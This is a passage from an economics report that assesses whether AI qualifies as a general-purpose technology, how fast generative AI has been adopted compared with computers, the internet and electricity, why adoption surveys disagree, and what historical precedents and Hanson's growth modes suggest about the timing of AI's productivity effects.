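Higher scores can also come simply from spending more. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a spring 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, points out that early progress in language models came mostly from making them larger. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. The review therefore looks for gains that don't require more spending, and finds them in both software and chips. Graphics processors, for example, went from 0.3 trillion calculations a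 second for $349 in 2007 to 15.1 trillion for $299 in 2024, nearly 60 times as many per dollar.

### Users' inventions

Baily and colleagues also give the fullest list of inventions that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) has prompted. It begins with ChatGPT, which let people use a language model without knowing how to program. Later examples include NotebookLM, a Google product that turns a user's documents into a discussion, and coding assistants that can change and test a program on their own. In healthcare, AI agents can make appointments and submit insurance claims. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, supplies software that helps engineers build AI into robots.

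Several of these are weak evidence for a criterion about users, because the companies that make the models also made the products. Eloundou and colleagues give a better example in Casetext, a legal research company. It built a tool for lawyers on top of a language model and designed it to reduce the risk of the model getting a case wrong.

A hospital or law firm that reorganised its work around AI would be a closer parallel to the electrified factory. Baily and colleagues say it is an open question whether enough organisations will do this, and they report that some companies' attempts to use generative AI have been disappointing. Overall, they find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology and "strong" evidence that it has the potential to be one.

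The exposure figures support the same distinction. Most of the potential they show depends on software that did not yet exist in 2023, which suggests that such software would be worth inventing. The figures do not show how much of it people have since invented, or how well it works.

### Bresnahan's doubts

Bresnahan himself has been cautious about calling AI a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he found that companies were using AI on a large scale for two purposes, matching consumers with products and running user interfaces. The businesses that used AI in these ways had revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars, but the largest effects were in a narrow range of industries that sold to mass markets.

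Bresnahan's *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024) explains why these uses might not spread easily. The early successes came in firms that did not need a "digital transformation", meaning a switch to running the business on software and data. Facebook's advertising, for example, was already entirely digital. A building supplier that takes orders by phone and keeps its stock records on paper would have to change much more before similar software could help. In Bresnahan's view, AI cannot become general-purpose without such changes.

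The firms that profited most from early AI were often the ones that had to change least, so their profits do not show that other firms would benefit from redesigning their work. This weakens the evidence that AI leads its users to invent.

Data can be a further obstacle. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the economist Carol Corrado said at a 2024 conference that a firm may be able to copy a competitor's AI software almost for free, but not the private data behind it. Each firm then has to collect its own data, which is expensive.

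At the same event, Bresnahan described American companies' use of AI as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". A couple of dozen companies had very impressive applications, but only about 6 percent of companies had any that their managers knew of. If other companies could match the leaders, he said, the result might be one of the greatest productivity revolutions ever. He thought easier-to-use software could help, as it had in the 1990s when graphical interfaces made personal computers usable by almost anyone.

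Bresnahan's evidence is strongest for the AI of the 2010s. Language models can work with ordinary documents, so some firms may need less preparation than they did for earlier kinds of AI. AI use has also spread since he spoke. About 17 percent of American firms were using AI in March 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Baily and colleagues cite. But that figure includes light use, so it doesn't show whether typical firms are coming closer to using AI as deeply as the leading firms he described.

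Bresnahan also called AI "basically a continuation of the computer and communications revolution". If he is right, AI may be a late stage of an existing general-purpose technology rather than a new one. Baily and colleagues point out that machine learning and other digital technologies already contribute to productivity growth, and that their contribution may be fading. Generative AI might therefore have to contribute a lot just to keep growth at its recent rate.

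### A technology or a system?

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argue that economists have put AI in the wrong category. They accept that AI improves and that it prompts related inventions. But they argue that a general-purpose technology is a single technology that goes into many products, while AI combines algorithms, computing power, data and a well-defined problem to work on. Different companies supply these parts, in markets with different rules and rates of progress.

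They prefer to call AI a large technical system in the making, a term for infrastructure such as a telephone network, in which many technologies and organisations have to work together. This choice affects what one expects to hold AI back. A forecaster who treats AI as one technology might look only at the quality of the models, but one who treats it as a system would also consider shortages of chips, access to data, and the power of the few companies that can afford to build it.

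Part of Vannuccini and Prytkova's case is out of date. They were writing about neural networks that each did one job, such as recognising images or translating text, so the breadth of "AI" came from grouping many separate programs under one name. A single language model can now do many of those jobs. Their argument about infrastructure is stronger, since language models depend on enormous data centres and the electricity to run them.

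However, a technology can be part of a large system and still be general-purpose, as electricity was. One of Bekar and colleagues' six tests even requires a cluster of supporting technologies. The argument is more useful as a warning about what AI depends on than as a reason to reject the label.

### The invention of a method of invention

Some economists also claim that AI is an invention of a method of invention, meaning an innovation that makes research itself more productive. The phrase goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches, whose 1957 paper studied the spread of hybrid corn in the United States. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding better varieties for particular places, so breeders had to apply it again to produce seed for each region. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite Griliches's idea as close to their own, but Baily and colleagues credit an earlier source, a 1925 book by the philosopher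 Alfred North Whitehead.

The categories of general-purpose technology and invention of a method of invention overlap but are not the same. An earlier version of the review, Brookings' *Generative AI at the crossroads*, gives the electric dynamo as an example of the first and the compound microscope as an example of the second. The dynamo made it more rewarding to redesign a factory, while the microscope made it easier to discover things.

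In terms of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a general-purpose technology raises the return on a user's research, and an invention of a method of invention reduces the cost of that research, C(T). In the example of the three industries, a redesign cost 10, and a better motor raised its return from 8 to 16. A better way of designing factories might instead cut the cost to 7, making the redesign worthwhile even with the old motor. A technology that did both would encourage invention in both ways.

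In 2019, Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern considered whether machine learning was an invention of this kind. They noted that much research is laborious searching, in which each additional attempt is expensive. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a strong alloy among 1,000 candidates, and each test costs $100. Testing them all would cost $100,000. If a program can reliably narrow the list to 50, testing costs $5,000. Researchers already use machine learning to predict the properties of new alloys in this way.

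Baily and colleagues ask what generative AI adds. They describe uses in four parts of research:

- In observation, it can fill in missing or blurred parts of an image, such as a picture of a distant galaxy.
- In analysis, it can detect attitudes and biases in large collections of text.
- In organisation, researchers can experiment on a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient or a factory, and need fewer physical facilities.
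- In communication, it can draft literature reviews and grant applications, though checking the drafts may use up the time saved.

Their statistics show that researchers are using AI, but not how much more they discover as a result. Scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude than of employment. Since 2023, about 60 public companies per quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when speaking to investors. US patents related to AI rose by about half, but they reached that level in 2019, well before ChatGPT. The patents are also mainly evidence of research into AI, rather than of the use of AI for research in other fields.

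Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate AI's economic effect directly. They separate the part of the economy that produces innovations from the part that uses them, and find that AI is already having a material effect on official US productivity figures. But they assume from the start that AI is both a general-purpose technology and an innovation in the method of innovation, so their estimate can't independently test either assumption.

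### How firmly AI qualifies

AI is probably a general-purpose technology. There is little doubt that it is improving or that it could be useful in most industries. But the evidence is weak that firms outside the software business are inventing new products and ways of working because of it. This is a serious gap, because such invention is what distinguishes a general-purpose technology from a product that is merely cheap and popular.

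The gap may be due to timing. Economists classified steam and electricity after watching users adapt to them for decades, which no one could have done for language models by 2026. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), who studied more than a century of change in the American labour market, say only that AI "could be" a general-purpose technology and that it is probably too early to judge its full effects.

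None of these tests measures general intelligence. Telecommunications did well in the ranking based on job advertisements, although a telephone network can't solve problems. Epoch AI's estimate holds the test score constant, so the price could keep falling even if models never became more capable. The exposure study comes closest, because it assesses what language models can do across many occupations. But it counts any task that a person could finish in half the time with a model's help, and a spreadsheet would have saved that much time on much of an accountant's work in 1980. The study does not measure whether a model could learn an unfamiliar job or do one without supervision.

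## Is AI spreading faster than earlier general-purpose technologies?

People have started using generative AI faster than they started using personal computers, the internet or electricity. AI's lead is clearest in this measure, first use. A forecaster could also compare how often people use a technology, how many firms use it, how much of the working day people spend using it, and how much it raises economic output. Nobody has yet established that AI leads in output.

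### First use

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on the Current Population Survey, a government survey that asked people in 1984 whether they directly used a computer for their job. They asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar question about use outside work. Respondents first read a definition with examples such as ChatGPT. The quarter who had never heard of generative AI skipped the remaining questions.

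The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample and might attract people who like technology. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the working-age population and compared them with other surveys. One was by the Pew Research Center, which draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent about half a year later, so the online panel does not seem to have inflated the result much.

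The table compares four technologies, starting from the year each first reached a mass market. The internet and personal computer figures come from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an early summary of the same research. The electricity figures come from *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), a report by CCIA, a technology trade association.

| Technology | Starting event | Who counts | Early use | Time to reach about 40% |
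|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | People aged 18–64 | 39% after 2 years | About 2 years |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | People of all ages | 20% after 2 years | About 5 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | People aged 18–64 | 20% after 3 years | About 12 years |
| Electricity | Edison's first US power station, 1882 | Households | 10% after about 30 years | More than 40 years |

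AI has kept its lead since then. In the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues raised their estimate for late 2024 to 45 percent. Their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, reached 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about seven years to reach 60 percent.

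The comparison depends on the starting events, which Bick and colleagues chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, would make the personal computer look slower. An earlier start for AI would narrow its lead. AI use reached 40 percent about six years after OpenAI's first generative pre-trained transformer in 2018, while the internet took only five years from 1995. But researchers had been sending messages over computer networks for more than two decades before 1995, so if AI is given an earlier start, the internet should be too. The mass-market dates are reasonable for comparing how quickly the public took up a finished product, but they leave out the years of development before it, which the historical lags for steam and electricity include.

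AI's lead over the computer at work was small at first but has since grown. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released, 25 percent of American workers used a computer for their job. Two years after ChatGPT was released, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs. That share was 41 percent at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT, and 45 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The 1984 question covered computers of every kind, so some workers who said yes were probably using terminals connected to older, larger machines.

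Outside work, the difference was much larger. In 1984, 5 percent of people used a computer at home, while 34 percent used generative AI outside work in 2024. Electricity also reached workplaces first. Electric motors supplied more than half of the power in American factories before a third of homes had electricity. AI has spread in the opposite order, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, another of Bick and colleagues' series, stood at 55 percent in the second quarter of 2026, ten percentage points above use at work.

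### Little new equipment

A household that wanted electricity in 1900 needed wiring and a line to a power station. A computer user in 1984 needed an expensive machine, and an internet user in 1995 needed a modem and a subscription as well. By 2022, 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 already lived in a household with internet access. They could open ChatGPT on a phone or computer they owned and type a request in ordinary English, usually for free. AI companies have had to build enormous data centres, but their customers don't buy or house that equipment.

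Workers can also start using AI without waiting for their employer. Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, sees a parallel in the early 2010s, when employees frustrated with their firm's official software signed up for web services on their own. Workers using AI on their own may help explain why early surveys of workers found much more AI use than surveys of firms did.

Low cost speeds up adoption but makes it a weaker sign of how useful a technology is. A firm that bought a computer for a clerk in 1984 must have expected it to be worth a good deal, whereas a clerk can try a free chatbot without expecting much from it. Bick and colleagues therefore warn that similar rates of use at work do not mean that AI and the computer bring similar benefits.

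### Why the surveys disagree

In 2025 and 2026, published estimates of AI use in business ranged from under 20 percent to almost 90 percent. Most of the range comes from differences in what the surveys count. In an economy of ten firms, for example, nine might have 10 employees each and not use AI, while the tenth has 110 employees, of whom 44 use AI and 11 use it every day. A survey of firms would find that 10 percent use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees would give 55 percent, because the tenth firm employs 110 of the 200 workers. A survey of workers would find that 22 percent use AI and 5.5 percent use it daily.

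American employment is similarly lopsided. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys, reports that 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

The Census Bureau asks businesses of all sizes whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Baily and colleagues cite 17 percent for March 2026, which is at the bottom of the 17 to 20 percent range that the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives for December 2025 to May 2026. The share rose to 25 percent in the survey period that ended on November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the consultancy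 Kent Applied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the share around the start of the year from 18 to 32 percent.

Gallup surveys employees instead. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that half of respondents in February 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 13 percent used it daily. By August, these shares were 53 and 16 percent, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. HatchWorks' *Generative AI statistics* (2026) reports the highest figure, from the consulting firm McKinsey, which found in 2025 that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function.

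| What the survey counts | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Census, in Kent Applied | October 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Census, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | Survey of Business Uncertainty, in Allen | November 2025 | 78% |
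| Organisations using AI in at least one function | McKinsey, in HatchWorks | 2025 | 88% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Bick and colleagues | April–June 2026 | 45% |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | Gallup | August 2026 | 53% |
| Employees who use AI daily | Gallup | August 2026 | 16% |

McKinsey's figure is high partly because McKinsey counts an organisation as using AI if even one department does, and large organisations have many departments. Its respondents also work for organisations around the world, many of them large, so they do not represent the typical American business.

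Weighting can't explain the whole gap, since the 32 and 78 percent figures are both weighted by employment. Allen suggests several other causes. The Census Bureau originally asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and businesses that have answered its survey before may still think that only substantial use counts. About a tenth of its respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may know more, but may also feel pressure to say their firm is keeping up.

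Changes in wording also make the trend harder to follow. The Census figure rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function. It then jumped to 17 percent, mostly because of the new question. The wording changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that people used to call it artificial intelligence. The share dipped slightly in the first survey with this wording and recovered in the second.

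Between those two changes, while the question stayed the same, reported use by firms rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in under a year, so use by firms is clearly growing. Use by workers is probably growing too, although the evidence is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys, notes that Gallup reports continued growth, as do Bick and colleagues, while Hartley and colleagues report a decline.

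### How much people use it

Nearly 90 percent of people who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford lab. Regular use has still grown quickly by historical standards. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 30 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly about two and a half years after its release. Weekly use is a stricter measure of adoption than owning a computer or having an electricity connection, and the estimate covers only one AI product.

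The share of working time spent using AI is much smaller than the share of workers who use it. In Bick and colleagues' 2024 surveys, about a third of the people who used AI for work spent an hour or more on it on the days they used it, and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes. They estimate that AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of American working hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the senior executives surveyed in four countries used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

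Bick and colleagues also ask users how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. According to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the answers imply a saving of 2.2 percent of all working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. The 2026 figure is equivalent to a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including the majority who don't use AI for their job and save nothing.

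AI use varies greatly by type of work. Gallup finds that 44 percent of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 29 percent in finance and between 8 and 17 percent in most other industries. Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores predicted quite well which occupations would use AI, but managers used it more than their scores implied, and office and administrative workers used it less.

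In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of conversations with Claude, but the ten most common, mostly related to coding, made up 24 percent of the sample. The range of tasks supports the view that AI has many uses, while the concentration suggests that people in most occupations have barely begun to use it.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software are more likely to hand over whole tasks than people who chat with it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 percent of these business uses were automation of this kind, compared with about half on the Claude website. Handing over a whole task is closer to redesigning the work than getting occasional help with a draft. But that business share had fallen sharply by February 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication, which attributes the fall to a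 change in how Anthropic classified the work. In the same data, use became slightly more concentrated among countries, with the top 20 accounting for 48 percent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 percent three months earlier.

These records cover one company's customers, who may not be typical. They also end when the conversation does, so Anthropic can see that someone asked for a report but not whether anyone read it. To help fill this gap, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a survey of users about how AI is changing their work.

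### Costs in common, benefits that differ

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, offer a way to explain why light use can spread so far ahead of heavy use. They argue that users of every general-purpose technology face costs of "co-invention", the work of adapting it to their own needs, but that the benefits differ between technologies. Steam supplied a new source of power, for example, and the internet made communication easier. Who adopts a technology, and for what, depends on both the costs and the benefits.

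Their internet evidence comes from an earlier study by Goldfarb, Chris Forman and Shane Greenstein. Email and web browsing required little co-invention, and businesses far from big cities adopted them readily, because cheap communication is worth more to firms a long way from their customers and suppliers. Complex uses, such as linking a firm's stock records to online ordering, were more common in cities, where firms could more easily hire people who knew how to build such systems.

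In 2023 they had less evidence about AI, and they extrapolated from a study of emergency departments by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer. The study used an algorithm to predict which patients were likely to be having a heart attack, and found that doctors were testing many low-risk patients and missing some high-risk ones. The distinct benefit here is better prediction. To gain from it, a hospital has to change whom its doctors test, which may involve retraining staff, rewriting rules and deciding who is to blame if the algorithm is wrong. The hospitals with the most to gain may also be the least able to make these changes.

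Language models, like the internet, seem to have easy and hard uses. Asking a chatbot to improve a letter is like sending an email, since it helps at once and nobody else has to change anything. Letting AI handle insurance claims is more like online ordering. If the parallel holds, we can infer little about when most firms will manage the hard uses from how quickly the easy ones spread.

### Productivity so far

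Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the United States had entered a "harvest phase", in which firms begin to earn returns on their earlier investment in AI. In the J-curve model he helped develop, this would mean that productivity had passed the dip and begun to climb. He cited US productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025. If AI caused that growth, the gains came only about three years after the release of ChatGPT, compared with a delay of about 40 years for electricity.

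Productivity growth has since slowed. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That is still respectable compared with the average of 2.4 percent a year during the computer revival of 1996–2001. But if productivity gains from AI had begun in 2025 and were spreading to more firms, one would expect growth to rise. A single year's growth, fast or slow, is not enough to show whether Brynjolfsson is right.

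The larger difficulty is working out how much of the growth AI caused. Output per hour rises whenever output grows faster than hours, which can happen because demand recovers, weak firms close, or nervous employers put off hiring. Bick and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. The share of working hours saved by AI rose by about half a percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026. If workers had used all of that time for equally useful work, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth, or about a fifth of the 2.7 percent. The true amount could be lower, because people may misjudge how much time they save or spend it on things other than work. It could also be higher, because the survey misses software that runs without a person operating it.

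Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is evidence against Brynjolfsson's view that the productivity gains have begun, but it doesn't rule it out, because a few firms can raise the national average. If firms that produce a tenth of national output become 10 percent more productive in a year, productivity across the economy rises by about 1 percent, even if it stays the same at every other firm.

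Another reason for doubt is that few firms seem to have finished the reorganising that would lead to gains from AI. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, only 26 percent of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its work.

American firms also report little effect on jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, when 95.7 percent of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The Bureau got nearly the same result when it asked the question two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

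The most careful evidence on individual workers comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, and linked the answers to official employment records. Most employers encouraged staff to use them, and many had their own chatbots. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who took up chatbots and those who did not, which accounts for differences that existed beforehand.

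Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out average changes larger than 2 percent in either measure two years after ChatGPT's release. But employers had created new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some users were moving into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more relevant. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that technology changes people's work well before it changes their pay or hours.

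The study is good evidence against an early upheaval in the labour market, but weaker evidence about output. Productivity could still have risen, because these records would not show the extra output of a worker who produced 10 percent more in the same hours for the same pay. The study also stops at the end of 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

### Adoption without reorganisation

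If everyone at two accounting firms uses AI every day, the surveys of use would put both firms in the same category. But accountants at the first firm may only ask a chatbot to polish their emails, while at the second, AI drafts every tax return, the accountants check only the unusual ones, and the firm has stopped billing by the hour. Only the second firm has gone beyond adoption, because it has changed how it works and charges.

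Productivity gains can come long after a technology is adopted, as they did with the computer. A quarter of American workers were using a computer in 1984, three years before Solow described his paradox and about a decade before productivity growth revived. A forecast based on the rapid adoption of the early 1980s would have put the revival far too early. AI has spread through workplaces faster than the computer did, which may bring the gains sooner, but firms can't reorganise much sooner just because their employees find chatbots easy to use.

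Adoption figures will also become less useful as they rise. Once nearly every worker uses AI, the share of users can barely grow, even if most of the reorganisation is still to come, as it was in many American factories after they electrified.

A few surveys have started to measure how deeply AI has changed work. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65 percent of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their own productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. Nobody asked factory workers in 1886 or office workers in 1985 a comparable question about electricity or the personal computer, so there is no way to tell whether 14 percent, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, is a fast or slow start.

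## Does the historical record justify expecting AI's effects to be gradual?

Language models have been in wide use for about four years, too short a time to show how quickly they will change the economy. People who expect gradual effects therefore point to steam, electricity and computing, which took decades to raise productivity, and argue that AI's users will have to overcome many of the same obstacles.

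### Four stages, each with its own limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, which draw on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
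| Methods | Large language models | Test scores | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

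Test scores are weak evidence of how close a method is to being a useful product. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend all day answering exam questions. Small error rates also add up over a long task. An AI assistant that gets each step of a court filing right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step filing without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time.

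Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that each stage depends on progress in the ones before it. The later stages also affect the earlier ones. Narayanan thinks AI can no longer improve by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. If he is right, slow adoption of today's AI products will delay better ones.

Many of the limits on how quickly AI can have effects lie outside the AI system, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a system can't remove those limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise. Inventing better equipment would not be enough, because the difficulty is in changing the institutions.

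In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on their AI as Normal Technology website, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and it affected the war immediately. If a company announced it had built AGI, other firms would still have to develop applications, train their staff and reorganise before the economy changed much.

Narayanan's best example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan adds that the reason doesn't seem to be any particular ability in which radiologists still beat AI, so a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiology is one hand-picked occupation, but it shows that a forecast based only on what AI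 can do can be badly wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many limits on AI should lie outside the system, and they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes it harder to use as a forecast. A hospital regulator may be right to insist on years of trials before an AI system treats patients without supervision, but it could still give in to pressure and allow it sooner.

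### Why some countries gain sooner than others

Comparisons between countries support the claim that some of the limits lie outside the technology. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because it spread machinery and better metalworking throughout its economy. He thinks this slower spread of mechanisation mattered more than the rapid growth of cotton textiles, which historians often concentrate on.

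Ding's theory could also explain why Japan did not overtake the United States. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of his book, notes that Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s. But the United States had a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, which helped its firms use computers more widely. Japan also suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s, so skills are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

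Narayanan and Kapoor use Ding's work to argue that it matters less which country builds AGI first than which one makes better use of AI. They wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in AI models, but that China was much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

If countries had access to the same inventions but gained from them at different speeds, something other than the inventions must have held the slower ones back. This supports the argument that AI's effects will be gradual, but it also means that the delay depends on more than the technology. The time American factories took to benefit from electricity may be a poor guide to how soon AI would benefit a country with better-trained workers or a government that removes obstacles faster.

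Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Crafts applied his work on earlier technologies to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he gives three reasons why those earlier technologies were slow to affect productivity: they improved step by step, the equipment got cheaper only gradually, and firms needed time to reorganise.

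Crafts thinks AI may be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution because it could make research more productive. In his view, the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run but did not bring rapid productivity growth at first. His history therefore supports expecting AI's effects to start slowly, but it allows for a very large change later.

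### How much can three cases show?

Economists agree on only three general-purpose technologies, and all three took effect slowly. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every frequency of slow cases, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After *n* cases, of which *s* were slow, the probability that the next will be slow is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Three slow cases out of three give 4/5, or an 80 percent chance that the next will be slow and a 20 percent chance that it won't. The evidence is weaker than three independent cases would be, because electricity replaced steam in many of the same factories.

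Economists identified past general-purpose technologies after they had succeeded. Their list leaves out promising inventions that came to little, so it can't show how often a technology like AI disappoints. The listed technologies may also have been slow to take effect partly because of how economists define the category. Bekar and colleagues' definition, for example, requires a technology to start out crude and become more complex. A technology that arrived nearly finished and delivered its benefits within five years would fail that test, however many industries used it.

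The length of the delay depends on the starting date. The productivity surge in American factories began in 1919, which was 37 years after Edison's first central station but only 25 years after 1894, when Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electricity era. A forecaster who wants to apply these figures to AI has to decide which events correspond:

| Event in AI's history | Matching event for electricity | Delay | Forecast date of AI's productivity surge |
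|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver, 1957 | Edison's station, 1882 | 37 years | 1994 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Edison's station, 1882 | 37 years | 2059 |
| AI assists at least 1% of working hours, 2024 | Electricity supplies 1% of factory power, 1894 | 25 years | 2049 |

The first forecast has already failed. One could reasonably reply that the General Problem Solver does not correspond to Edison's station because it was not a commercial product. But choosing the right match requires judging which stage of development matters, and we can't determine that from the dates alone.

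Finally, electric motors had to replace steam engines that still worked, whereas language models mostly replace or assist human effort. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) suggest that AI could have effects as large as electricity's in a much shorter time because so many information technologies already incorporate it. They present this as plausible rather than as an estimate, and having AI in existing technologies doesn't shorten delays unrelated to equipment, such as the time it takes to change laws.

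### What happens if the list includes farming?

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's longer list includes the domestication of plants and animals. Including farming makes the average delay longer, since it took thousands of years to spread. But farming is also a different kind of event, because it permanently raised the growth rate of output as well as output itself. The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate again.

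The economist Robin Hanson built a forecast on these changes. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the data well:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
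|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | No earlier economic mode |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | About 140 times as fast |

The date for industry looks late because Hanson's model treats the industrial transition as very gradual. He combines an old mode, x, with a new one, y, using the formula

total output = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

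The number a determines how abrupt the change is. When it is large, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so growth speeds up suddenly once the new mode overtakes the old one. When it is close to zero, the two modes reinforce each other and growth speeds up slowly. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for land, while industry and farming helped each other. He estimated that the world economy was actually doubling roughly every 15 years around 2000, because the transition to industry was still under way.

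If another growth mode were 140 times as fast as industry, output would double every 6.3 ÷ 140 years, or a little over two weeks. Hanson thinks such a change might come within the next century, and writes in a later version of the paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

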